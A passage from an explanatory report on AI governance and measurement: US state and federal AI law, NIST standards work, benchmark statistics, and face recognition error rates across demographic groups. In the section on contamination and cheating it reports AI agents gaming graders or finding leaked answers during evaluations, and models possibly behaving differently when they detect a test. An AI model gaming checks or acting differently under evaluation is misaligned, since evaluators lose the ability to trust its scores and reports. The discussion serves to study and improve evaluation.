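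California's law on frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. They must then follow the plan, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Because both laws deal with catastrophes, they give legal weight to NIST's guidance on security testing but very little to its guidance on bias.

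### Federal preemption

Congress could remove much of this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House asked for preemption in a March 2026 legislative framework. Its earlier AI Action Plan tied federal funding to states' regulation of AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, but neither the plan nor the framework can repeal a state law.

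The most detailed bipartisan proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use or deployment. Federal duties, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

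Trahan argues that the draft creates real accountability for the most powerful systems without stifling innovation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that it turns the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling and would stop states from responding to new harms. The draft's distinction between developing AI and using it matters to the dispute over NIST. A state could still forbid an employer to use a discriminatory ranking program, but requiring the developer to test its training data for bias might count as regulating development. The draft's own requirements would not fill that gap because they address catastrophes.

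By early December, Congress had not passed a law generally preempting state AI laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but expected no quick result. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though a federal standard may follow.

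### Courts and reasonable care

Even without an AI statute, an injured person can sue for negligence, and the court must then decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. Judges often let lawyers present voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. A patient whom the triage model misclassified could point out that the hospital did none of the fairness testing recommended in the AI RMF. If the hospital had followed the framework, it could use its records in its defense.

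Neither argument would settle the case. In March 1928 a storm off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges that the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. By the same reasoning, a judge could find a hospital negligent even if it had followed the same framework as everyone else. This uncertainty is one reason companies ask legislatures for safe harbors.

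### From a NIST draft to an international standard

Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. An international standard can therefore become part of the laws of many countries. In 2001 NIST approved the Advanced Encryption Standard, an encryption method designed by two Belgian cryptographers, for government use. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, included it in one of their standards in 2005.

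For AI, the relevant body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organization manages AI. Outside auditors can certify companies against it. Each country has one vote on the subcommittee. ANSI holds the American membership, so NIST can contribute experts and text but cannot vote.

The zero drafts are NIST's attempt to supply that text sooner. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group for AI standards, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people kept telling the agency they need some standards as soon as possible and that a much wider range of experts should help write them. These goals conflict because a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects the wider input first. It selects a topic, publishes an outline or concept paper, revises the draft through rounds of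 public comment, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

If NIST submits a draft to SC 42, national members first vote on whether to take up the project, and at least five of them must commit experts. A working group then revises the text and the subcommittee comments on it. At the main vote, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The process commonly takes about three years. A good first draft can shorten the early stages, but NIST expects its texts to change.

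The pilot has two topics. The first is public documentation of models and datasets. In July, NIST released a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), and took comments until September 16. The draft lists the fields that a public record of a model or dataset should or could contain. The second topic, testing and evaluation, had only a draft outline by the end of July. That document will offer a general approach rather than focus on specific test methods, so a company could follow the eventual standard without learning how to test for either racial bias or help with a weapon. NIST left out two other topics it had offered: technical terminology and measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content.

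### Harmonized standards in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The Act describes most of its requirements in general terms and relies on standards for the detail. Under Article 40, if a company follows a harmonized standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's *Official Journal*.

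A maker of a ranking program can still choose another method, but it must then show on its own that its training data meet the law's requirements. If it follows the standard, an authority that objects has to overcome the presumption. The presumption is a stronger reward than the Texas defense because it applies before anything has gone wrong and covers duties the company cannot avoid.

In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation in October 2025. That month the two bodies also adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026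 to as late as December 2027. Until the Commission cites a standard, no company can claim the presumption of conformity from it.

The Europeans could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organization manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage its own risks well and still treat applicants unfairly.

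### The case for voluntary standards and the case against

Supporters say voluntary guidance is faster than law. NIST published the AI RMF two years after Congress ordered it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by late 2025 the EU was discussing how long to postpone the Act's main duties. Critics can reply that missing standards caused much of that delay. Both points are fair, because one agency can write a guideline quickly, while a consensus standard often takes as long as a statute.

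Another argument is that the engineers who build AI systems know how they fail, and few legislators do. But the engineers' employers have to pay for whatever the standard requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards came from companies and consultancies. Civil society groups can seldom afford to send someone to years of meetings. Supporters answer that recognized standards bodies must balance interests and hear appeals, and that anyone can comment on a zero draft by email. Those comments help at the start, but only participants who can stay until the end vote on the final standard.

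Supporters also expect more companies to adopt guidance that does not threaten them. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine, warns that if American AI becomes much harder to develop or deploy than foreign AI, users may move to less transparent products. But a careless company can decline to adopt voluntary guidance. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk. Supporters can reply that buyers, insurers and courts also put pressure on companies. The MORSECORP case shows that such pressure can be real, but it depended on three things that much voluntary AI guidance lacks: a contract that made the guideline compulsory, a score that an outsider could check,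 and a penalty for a false score.

### The companies' accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

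The companies later agreed on dates. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No date is set for completing an audit.

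Unlike a standard, the accord has no published method for checking compliance. A standard for testing a model's safeguards would describe the procedure and what counts as passing, so two competent auditors should reach similar results. Under the accord, one auditor might read a company's policies for a week while another spends three months attacking its model, and both companies would have kept the promise. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the omissions. The companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 had the same weakness. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit.

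The accord could still lead to binding obligations. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that legislators may eventually turn the accord's measures into law. If a company included the promised audit in the plan it publishes under California's law, the state's attorney general could also penalize it for skipping the audit.

### What a missing harm means for everyone who cites the standard

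If NIST leaves a harm out of a standard or guideline, every law and contract that relies on the text alone leaves it out too. In Texas this could happen without a vote by the state's legislators, because the defense in the Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. If NIST deleted harmful bias from the next version, a company could qualify for the defense without looking for such bias. Federal regulations that incorporate a standard avoid this problem because they normally specify the edition, and an agency has to act before a new one applies.

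Civil rights law would still forbid discrimination, but a rejected applicant would find it harder to show what a careful employer should have tested. Similarly, if no standards body or agency publishes a sound method for measuring whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer in California has no recognized method to include in its plan, and the attorney general can hold the developer only to the method it chose itself.

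## What makes a measurement of an AI system sound?

Errors in a test affect any law or contract that relies on it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the AI RMF and the EU AI Act make benchmark scores more consequential, even though neither mandates a particular benchmark, because companies and buyers may use scores to show compliance or to choose a product. A score can mislead because the test measures something other than what its users think, or because chance affected the result too much. Even an accurate score may stop being a good guide once people start using the system. These problems arise in the same way in tests for racial bias and in tests for whether a system will help with a weapon.

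Suppose the hospital with the triage model also wants a language model, a system that reads and writes text, to answer nurses' questions about medicines. Before buying one, it needs to know how often the answers are right.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the Center's research blog, gives mathematics as an example. A developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark has shown only that it correctly answers a set of math problems. The model might, for instance, have memorized standard solutions.

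People often read too much into scores on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had beaten people with PhDs on these questions. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD holder in every respect, but "PhD-level" soon became a common description of AI models.

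The score does not support that description. A working chemist has to choose a problem, design an experiment and notice when an instrument is faulty, and a multiple-choice test includes none of this. The question writers labeled each question by difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level. If a high score meant that a model had progressed through the subject as a human student does, models should find the expert questions hardest. But when NIST analyzed the answers of 22 models, the typical difficulty was nearly the same for every label. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that study, offers two explanations: models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, nobody can convert the score into a level of human education. The score does support the narrower claim that the model can pick the right answer to many hard written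 questions in three sciences.

Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality tests, and two of the checks they use also work for AI. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same trait. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not simply follow those of tests of something else. A benchmark for medical judgment would fail the second check if models' scores on it almost exactly matched their scores on a reading test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

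### The steps of NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline, sets out nine practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in which software submits the questions and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect the Center's experience of evaluating models with American AI organizations. The guideline is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31.

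The first two practices concern the objective and the choice of benchmark. An evaluator writes down how people will use the result and what quality the test should measure. To decide whether nurses may consult the model about drug interactions, the hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong and how dangerous its wrong answers are. An average score can hide dangerous answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's observation that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The hospital should worry most about the model's worst answers, while someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon should worry about its best ones, because an attacker can keep asking until one works. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups objected, in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated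 Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), that this part of the draft lacks guidance on discrimination.

The evaluator then records whether each candidate benchmark measures the quality directly or is a proxy for it. For the hospital, a medical licensing exam would be a proxy. Two hundred past questions from its nurses, answered by its pharmacists, would be closer to a direct measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government testing bodies that builds on NIST's draft, advises evaluators to read test items by hand where they can and to check that the difficulty is suitable. If every leading model scores near the top, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. A baseline also helps evaluators interpret a score. If nurses using the current reference book get 60% of the questions right, a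 model that gets 70% might be an improvement, but if the nurses get 95%, the same model would be a hazard.

The next four practices cover designing the protocol (the detailed procedure for the test), writing the code, running the test and debugging it. NIST's design principles include comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and getting the best performance out of a model, and these can conflict. To make scores comparable, an evaluator might give every model the same instructions, but wording that suits one model may work poorly for another, whose low score is then weak evidence about its abilities. An evaluator who wants to find the upper limit will adjust the wording for each model and turn up its reasoning effort, meaning how much it works through a problem before answering. This costs more, and the hospital learns little from the result if nurses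 will use a cheaper setting.

An evaluator who tries fifty versions of the wording and reports the highest score has partly measured luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the rest for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the last set while tuning. This split makes the final score less precise on small benchmarks. If the hospital kept only 50 of its 200 questions for the final score, its margin of error would double.

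The network also advises starting with a small run, keeping complete logs, and recording the model's version and provider, because the same model can have different capabilities when served by different companies. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft covers time and money budgets for agents and rules for when to stop. Debugging mostly means reading what the model wrote. If the answer key has "0.5 g" and the model writes "500 mg", a crude scoring program will mark a correct answer wrong. Many evaluators use a second language model as the judge. It can recognize that the doses are equal but makes its own mistakes, so evaluators should compare a sample of its decisions with human ones.

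The last three practices concern statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and making qualified claims. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid generalizing beyond what the benchmark covers. To make a qualified claim, an evaluator would report, with a margin of error, that the model correctly answered 70% of attempts at 200 questions from one hospital's nurses, at a stated setting and without internet access, instead of claiming that it "understands medicines."

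### How much uncertainty is there in a score of 70%?

Suppose the hospital's model answers each of the 200 questions five times and gets 700 of the 1,000 answers right. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual margin at 95% confidence, about ±2.8 points. A range calculated this way should include the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

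The answers are not independent, though. A model that knows ibuprofen is risky for patients on the blood thinner warfarin will probably get that question right all five times, and the last four answers add little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation between answers to the same question, which is 0 if knowing one answer does not help to predict another and 1 if all five always agree. They then calculate a design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance:

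design effect = 1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 answers contain only as much information as 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294, independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 3.4, from ±2.8 points to about ±5.2. For the same score and correlation, other test designs would have these margins:

| Test design | Margin at 95% confidence |
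|---|---|
| 200 questions, one answer each | ±6.4 points |
| 200 questions, five answers each | ±5.2 points |
| 200 questions, an unlimited number of answers each | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 questions, one answer each | ±2.8 points |

Repeating questions improves a measurement a little at first and then hardly at all, so a hospital that can collect 1,000 answers should write more questions if it can.

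These margins assume that the hospital wants to know how the model would do on other questions like the 200 in the test. A score can also describe its performance on those 200 questions alone. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the potential questions similar to them.

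For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, because the evaluator cares only about these 200. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. In the example, 60% of the variance lies between questions and 40% within them, so the margin is 2.8 × √0.4, or about ±1.8 points. The same data give a margin of ±5.2 points for generalized accuracy, so the coin-toss figure of ±2.8 is wrong for both.

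The distinction can affect whether one model appears better than another. Suppose a second model scores 66% in the same test with the same correlation. On these 200 questions, the margin of error for the difference between the models' scores is about ±2.6 points, so the four-point lead is statistically significant. For similar questions in general, the margin is about ±7.5 points if a question's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, and the lead could easily be an accident of which questions the hospital chose. The margin is smaller if the same questions are hard for both models, because a hard selection then lowers both scores.

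### The model in NIST AI 800-3

Evaluators can estimate both quantities from averages alone, which NIST calls a regression-free method. Keller and colleagues compare it with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then

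log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2, and a 95% chance for one of difficulty −2. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers to estimate and difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. To find generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the chance of a correct answer, *p*, over the whole curve. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, this AI model's average is about 65%. That is lower than its 73% on a question of average difficulty because hard questions reduce its chance of a correct answer more than easy ones raise it.

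Assuming that question difficulty follows a bell curve lets an evaluator learn more from the same answers, particularly when many AI models have taken the test. If nearly every model fails a question, the question is probably hard, and one model's failure on it is weaker evidence of low ability. The method can mislead if the assumption is badly wrong, as when a benchmark mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones and has none in between. The statistical model provides some ways to check for this, and averages require fewer assumptions.

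The researchers tried the methods on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which tests knowledge in several languages). In NIST's published results for GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy scores but different margins of error. The common practice of dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions made the margins much too wide for benchmark accuracy and was valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy. Running more trials per question narrowed the margins, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking that was sound for the benchmark did not necessarily hold for similar questions.

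The analysis also found differences that average scores don't show. A set of models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid logic. When asked the same question again, the models answered more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, and more of the variation on the table task came from differences between questions. If the hospital's model behaved as these models did on the table task, pharmacists could look for the subjects it gets wrong and tell nurses not to ask about them, but this wouldn't work if its errors varied erratically from one attempt to the next.

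Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make this kind of reliability a separate goal of evaluation. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and varying the wording and conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may be more reliable, but the finding is a reason to test reliability separately from accuracy.

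No statistical method can correct for a poor choice of questions. Generalized accuracy means accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, but benchmark authors rarely draw their questions at random from such a population, and often nobody could list everything in it. If the hospital collected its 200 questions on weekday mornings, even a correct margin of error would not apply to the questions nurses ask at night.

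### Contamination and cheating

A model may have seen the test questions during training, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose the hospital took its questions from a public website, and the model had memorized the answers to 20 of the 200. It could score 70% overall but only 67% on the other 180. The confidence interval would not reveal this, because memorized answers raise the score every time. Practice with a benchmark's format can inflate scores too. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or answers private.

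Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST defines cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators have implemented it. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. The Center searched its old test records for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, for instance online. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. The Center found both in coding and cybersecurity tests. Agents succeeded by cheating in well under 1% of runs on two public benchmarks, and in a few percent of runs on one internal benchmark. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases.

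An error of a few percent is small in an average score, but it is more serious if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something at all, because a single false success could change the conclusion. The Center recommends reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes and stating the rules in the task. Cutting off the internet removes one source of answers, but it also makes the test less realistic if users will give the agent internet access. Stating the rules also helps because evaluators may disagree about what counts as cheating, and some tests involve web searches that would break the rules of others.

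Scoring errors can make a model look worse as well. Researchers at Princeton University found mistakes in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent that was confident and right could lose points for overconfidence. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The network recommends reporting any sign of this, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

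### Tests on unpublished data

NIST is trying to prevent contamination with its AI Technology Evaluation program, or AITE, which tests models on unpublished data. In its road map of July 24, 2026, NIST (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot obtain and a meaningful task to perform on it. Model providers submit AI models, which NIST runs on the data in a closed environment. Data providers learn how leading models handle their problem, and model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same measure. NIST plans to post the scores and their uncertainty on a public leaderboard.

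The program started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests use images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data, and events in video. NIST intends to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. The first results therefore provide little evidence about AI in general, and none of the three tests concerns discrimination or weapons.

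Secret questions make construct validity harder to check, because outsiders cannot read them and have to trust NIST and the data provider. Secrecy also gives weaker protection if developers can submit many versions of a model, because a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest gradually fits the model to the hidden data without seeing it. Limiting repeat submissions or regularly changing the data would reduce this risk.

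### What government testers agree on

Other governments also need comparable tests, and in November 2024 the Center helped start the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Center hosted members and industry in San Diego in December 2025, and their preliminary consensus reflects much of the Center's own work.

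The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, listed eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it.
2. Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the model's settings to the purpose, whether that is its best performance or its performance in expected use.
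4. Check the quality of the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
6. Make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
7. Strengthen validity by estimating uncertainty and testing under realistic conditions.
8. Consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work in one and fail in another.

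Members disagreed on whether every evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the quality being tested could lead to harm. A tester with a risk model for the hospital would trace the path from a wrong answer to an overdose and examine each step, including whether a pharmacist would catch the error. Some participants pointed out that many useful tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, do not measure risk.

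In July 2026 the network finished its guide for independent evaluators, and three members published their views on other open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes those views. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to work out first which results would change a decision, then start with light tests. Canada's favors as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate a test. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

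### Laboratory scores and effects in use

Supporters of a sociotechnical approach object that even a laboratory test of the whole system can miss what happens once people and institutions use it. Suppose the hospital's model improves and gets 95% of the test questions right. A tired nurse may forget to mention that the patient has kidney disease, trust a fluent answer, and skip the call to the pharmacist that she would have made before. Medication errors could then increase even though the model still scores 95%. A weaker model might reduce errors if it prompted nurses to check doses more carefully.

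The objection is even stronger for agents. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* argues that many evaluation practices suit static or narrow models better than systems that act over time, interact with users and pursue open-ended goals. The people who could improve these practices often lack some of the necessary knowledge. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says in GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that developers may not know all the eventual uses of their systems, but probably measure those systems better than many deployers could.

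Laboratory tests still have advantages over studies of real use. Evaluators can repeat them cheaply, give every model the same problem and find a fault before it hurts a patient. For a dangerous capability, waiting to observe the effect in the world would allow the harm that testing is meant to prevent. The objection is therefore strongest against treating a benchmark score as a forecast of outcomes, and much weaker against using benchmarks as a first screen.

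NIST largely accepts the objection. It says in its announcement of AI 800-2 that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and it has begun work on other methods. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is meant to assess real-world impact. An organization starts from its own objectives and puts a system through "events", which use "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The hospital might use a benchmark and a simulated night shift as events, and collect data on accuracy, nurses' reliance on the model and how long they take to act. Corporate Compliance Insights sees starting from objectives as a guard against a common failure, in which an organization becomes good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

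This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two hospitals that design their own assessments may each learn what they need to know, but a third could not easily use their results to choose between two products. NIST's other project of this kind, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, comes closer to a common method by combining tests of the model with attempts to break it and trials with human users. Five organizations took part in its pilot. In its November 2025 report on the pilot, NIST listed capturing measurement uncertainty among the improvements still in development, so this more realistic method did not yet have the error margins that AI 800-3 provides for benchmarks.

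## How does NIST measure harms that AI systems already cause?

NIST's best measurements of a present harm come from its tests of face recognition, whose errors can lead police to arrest the wrong person or a shop guard to throw out an innocent customer. Face recognition is easier to test than hiring or lending programs because passport, visa and police records usually show whether two photographs are of the same person. NIST's measurements are much less useful when people dispute the right answer, or when the harm appears only once a system is in use.

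### Two kinds of error

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system declares a match. In a false match it confuses two people, and in a false non-match it fails to link two photographs of one person. The rates are:

false match rate = comparisons of different people that score at or above the threshold / all comparisons of different people

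false non-match rate = comparisons of the same person that score below the threshold / all comparisons of the same person

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches. Operators usually set one threshold for everybody, since the system can't adjust it to the person in the picture. At that threshold, either error rate can be higher for one group than for another. NIST calls this gap a demographic differential and avoids the word "bias", which means different things to statisticians, sociologists and engineers.

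One-to-one comparison checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. One-to-many search compares a face with everyone in a database, called a gallery, to find out who the person is. A false non-match in a one-to-one check usually means the user has to try again, while a false match in a one-to-many search can put the wrong person under suspicion.

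### The 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four existing US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and border-crossing photographs. The mugshots included a record of race. For the other three collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries that had seen little long-distance immigration.

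NIST found that false match rates in face recognition often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

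Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, so the faces alone do not explain the pattern. Differences in training data could explain it, but the researchers did not investigate causes.

False non-matches followed a different pattern. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of any group, but on the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. A statement that an algorithm "works worse" on some group therefore means little without knowing which error and which kind of photograph it refers to. Many news reports on the subject also made the mistake of citing two well-known studies of software that guesses a person's sex but does not identify anyone.

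NIST tested one-to-many search on a single FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and reported higher rates of false positives for African American women. But the researchers could detect no difference in false positives between groups in highly accurate algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, which shows that developers did not have to give up accuracy to treat people more equally.

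### Results since 2019

The algorithms in that study are now at least seven years old, and few operators are probably still using them. NIST has kept testing new ones, and by March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

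Face recognition has become much more accurate. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) described adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Given a full-profile photograph of him taken ten years later, current algorithms picked out the portrait. Differences between groups persist in many products. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother reported about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Age, sex and origin all contribute to this more than 200-fold difference.

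One-to-many results need more care because false alarm rates also depend on who is in the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searching a gallery of about 350,000 people with 858,098 photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery gives a false alarm. With one algorithm, Grother found that the rate for East Asian women was 1 in 16, or 31 times as high. But the gallery holds about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so there are more possible lookalikes. Dividing 31 by 3.4 gives a rate per comparison that is roughly nine times as high. For another of NIST's example algorithms, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST summarizes that leading algorithms are very accurate and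 "generally distribute errors unevenly", with exceptions, so buyers need to know their own algorithm.

Critics in Tech Policy Press objected that NIST's photographs are cleaner than those cameras take in streets and shops. NIST concedes that it does not have images with every kind of defect, but points out that the large differences in false matches between groups occur even with good portraits. Poor photographs raise false non-match rates, but their effect on false matches is less settled. Grother showed that very low resolution can cause false matches, while NIST says that poor quality may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm. NIST's figures are therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but weaker evidence of its size on a particular camera.

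### From an error rate to a false accusation

Suppose an algorithm makes 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons of different people in group A and 1 per 1,000 in group B. In a million such comparisons for each group, it will make about 10 false matches in group A and 1,000 in group B.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* answers such comparisons by pointing to how small the rates are. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, where the system makes one comparison. A search makes many. If the false match rate is FMR and the gallery holds N people, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it gives at least one false match is

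1 − (1 − FMR)^N

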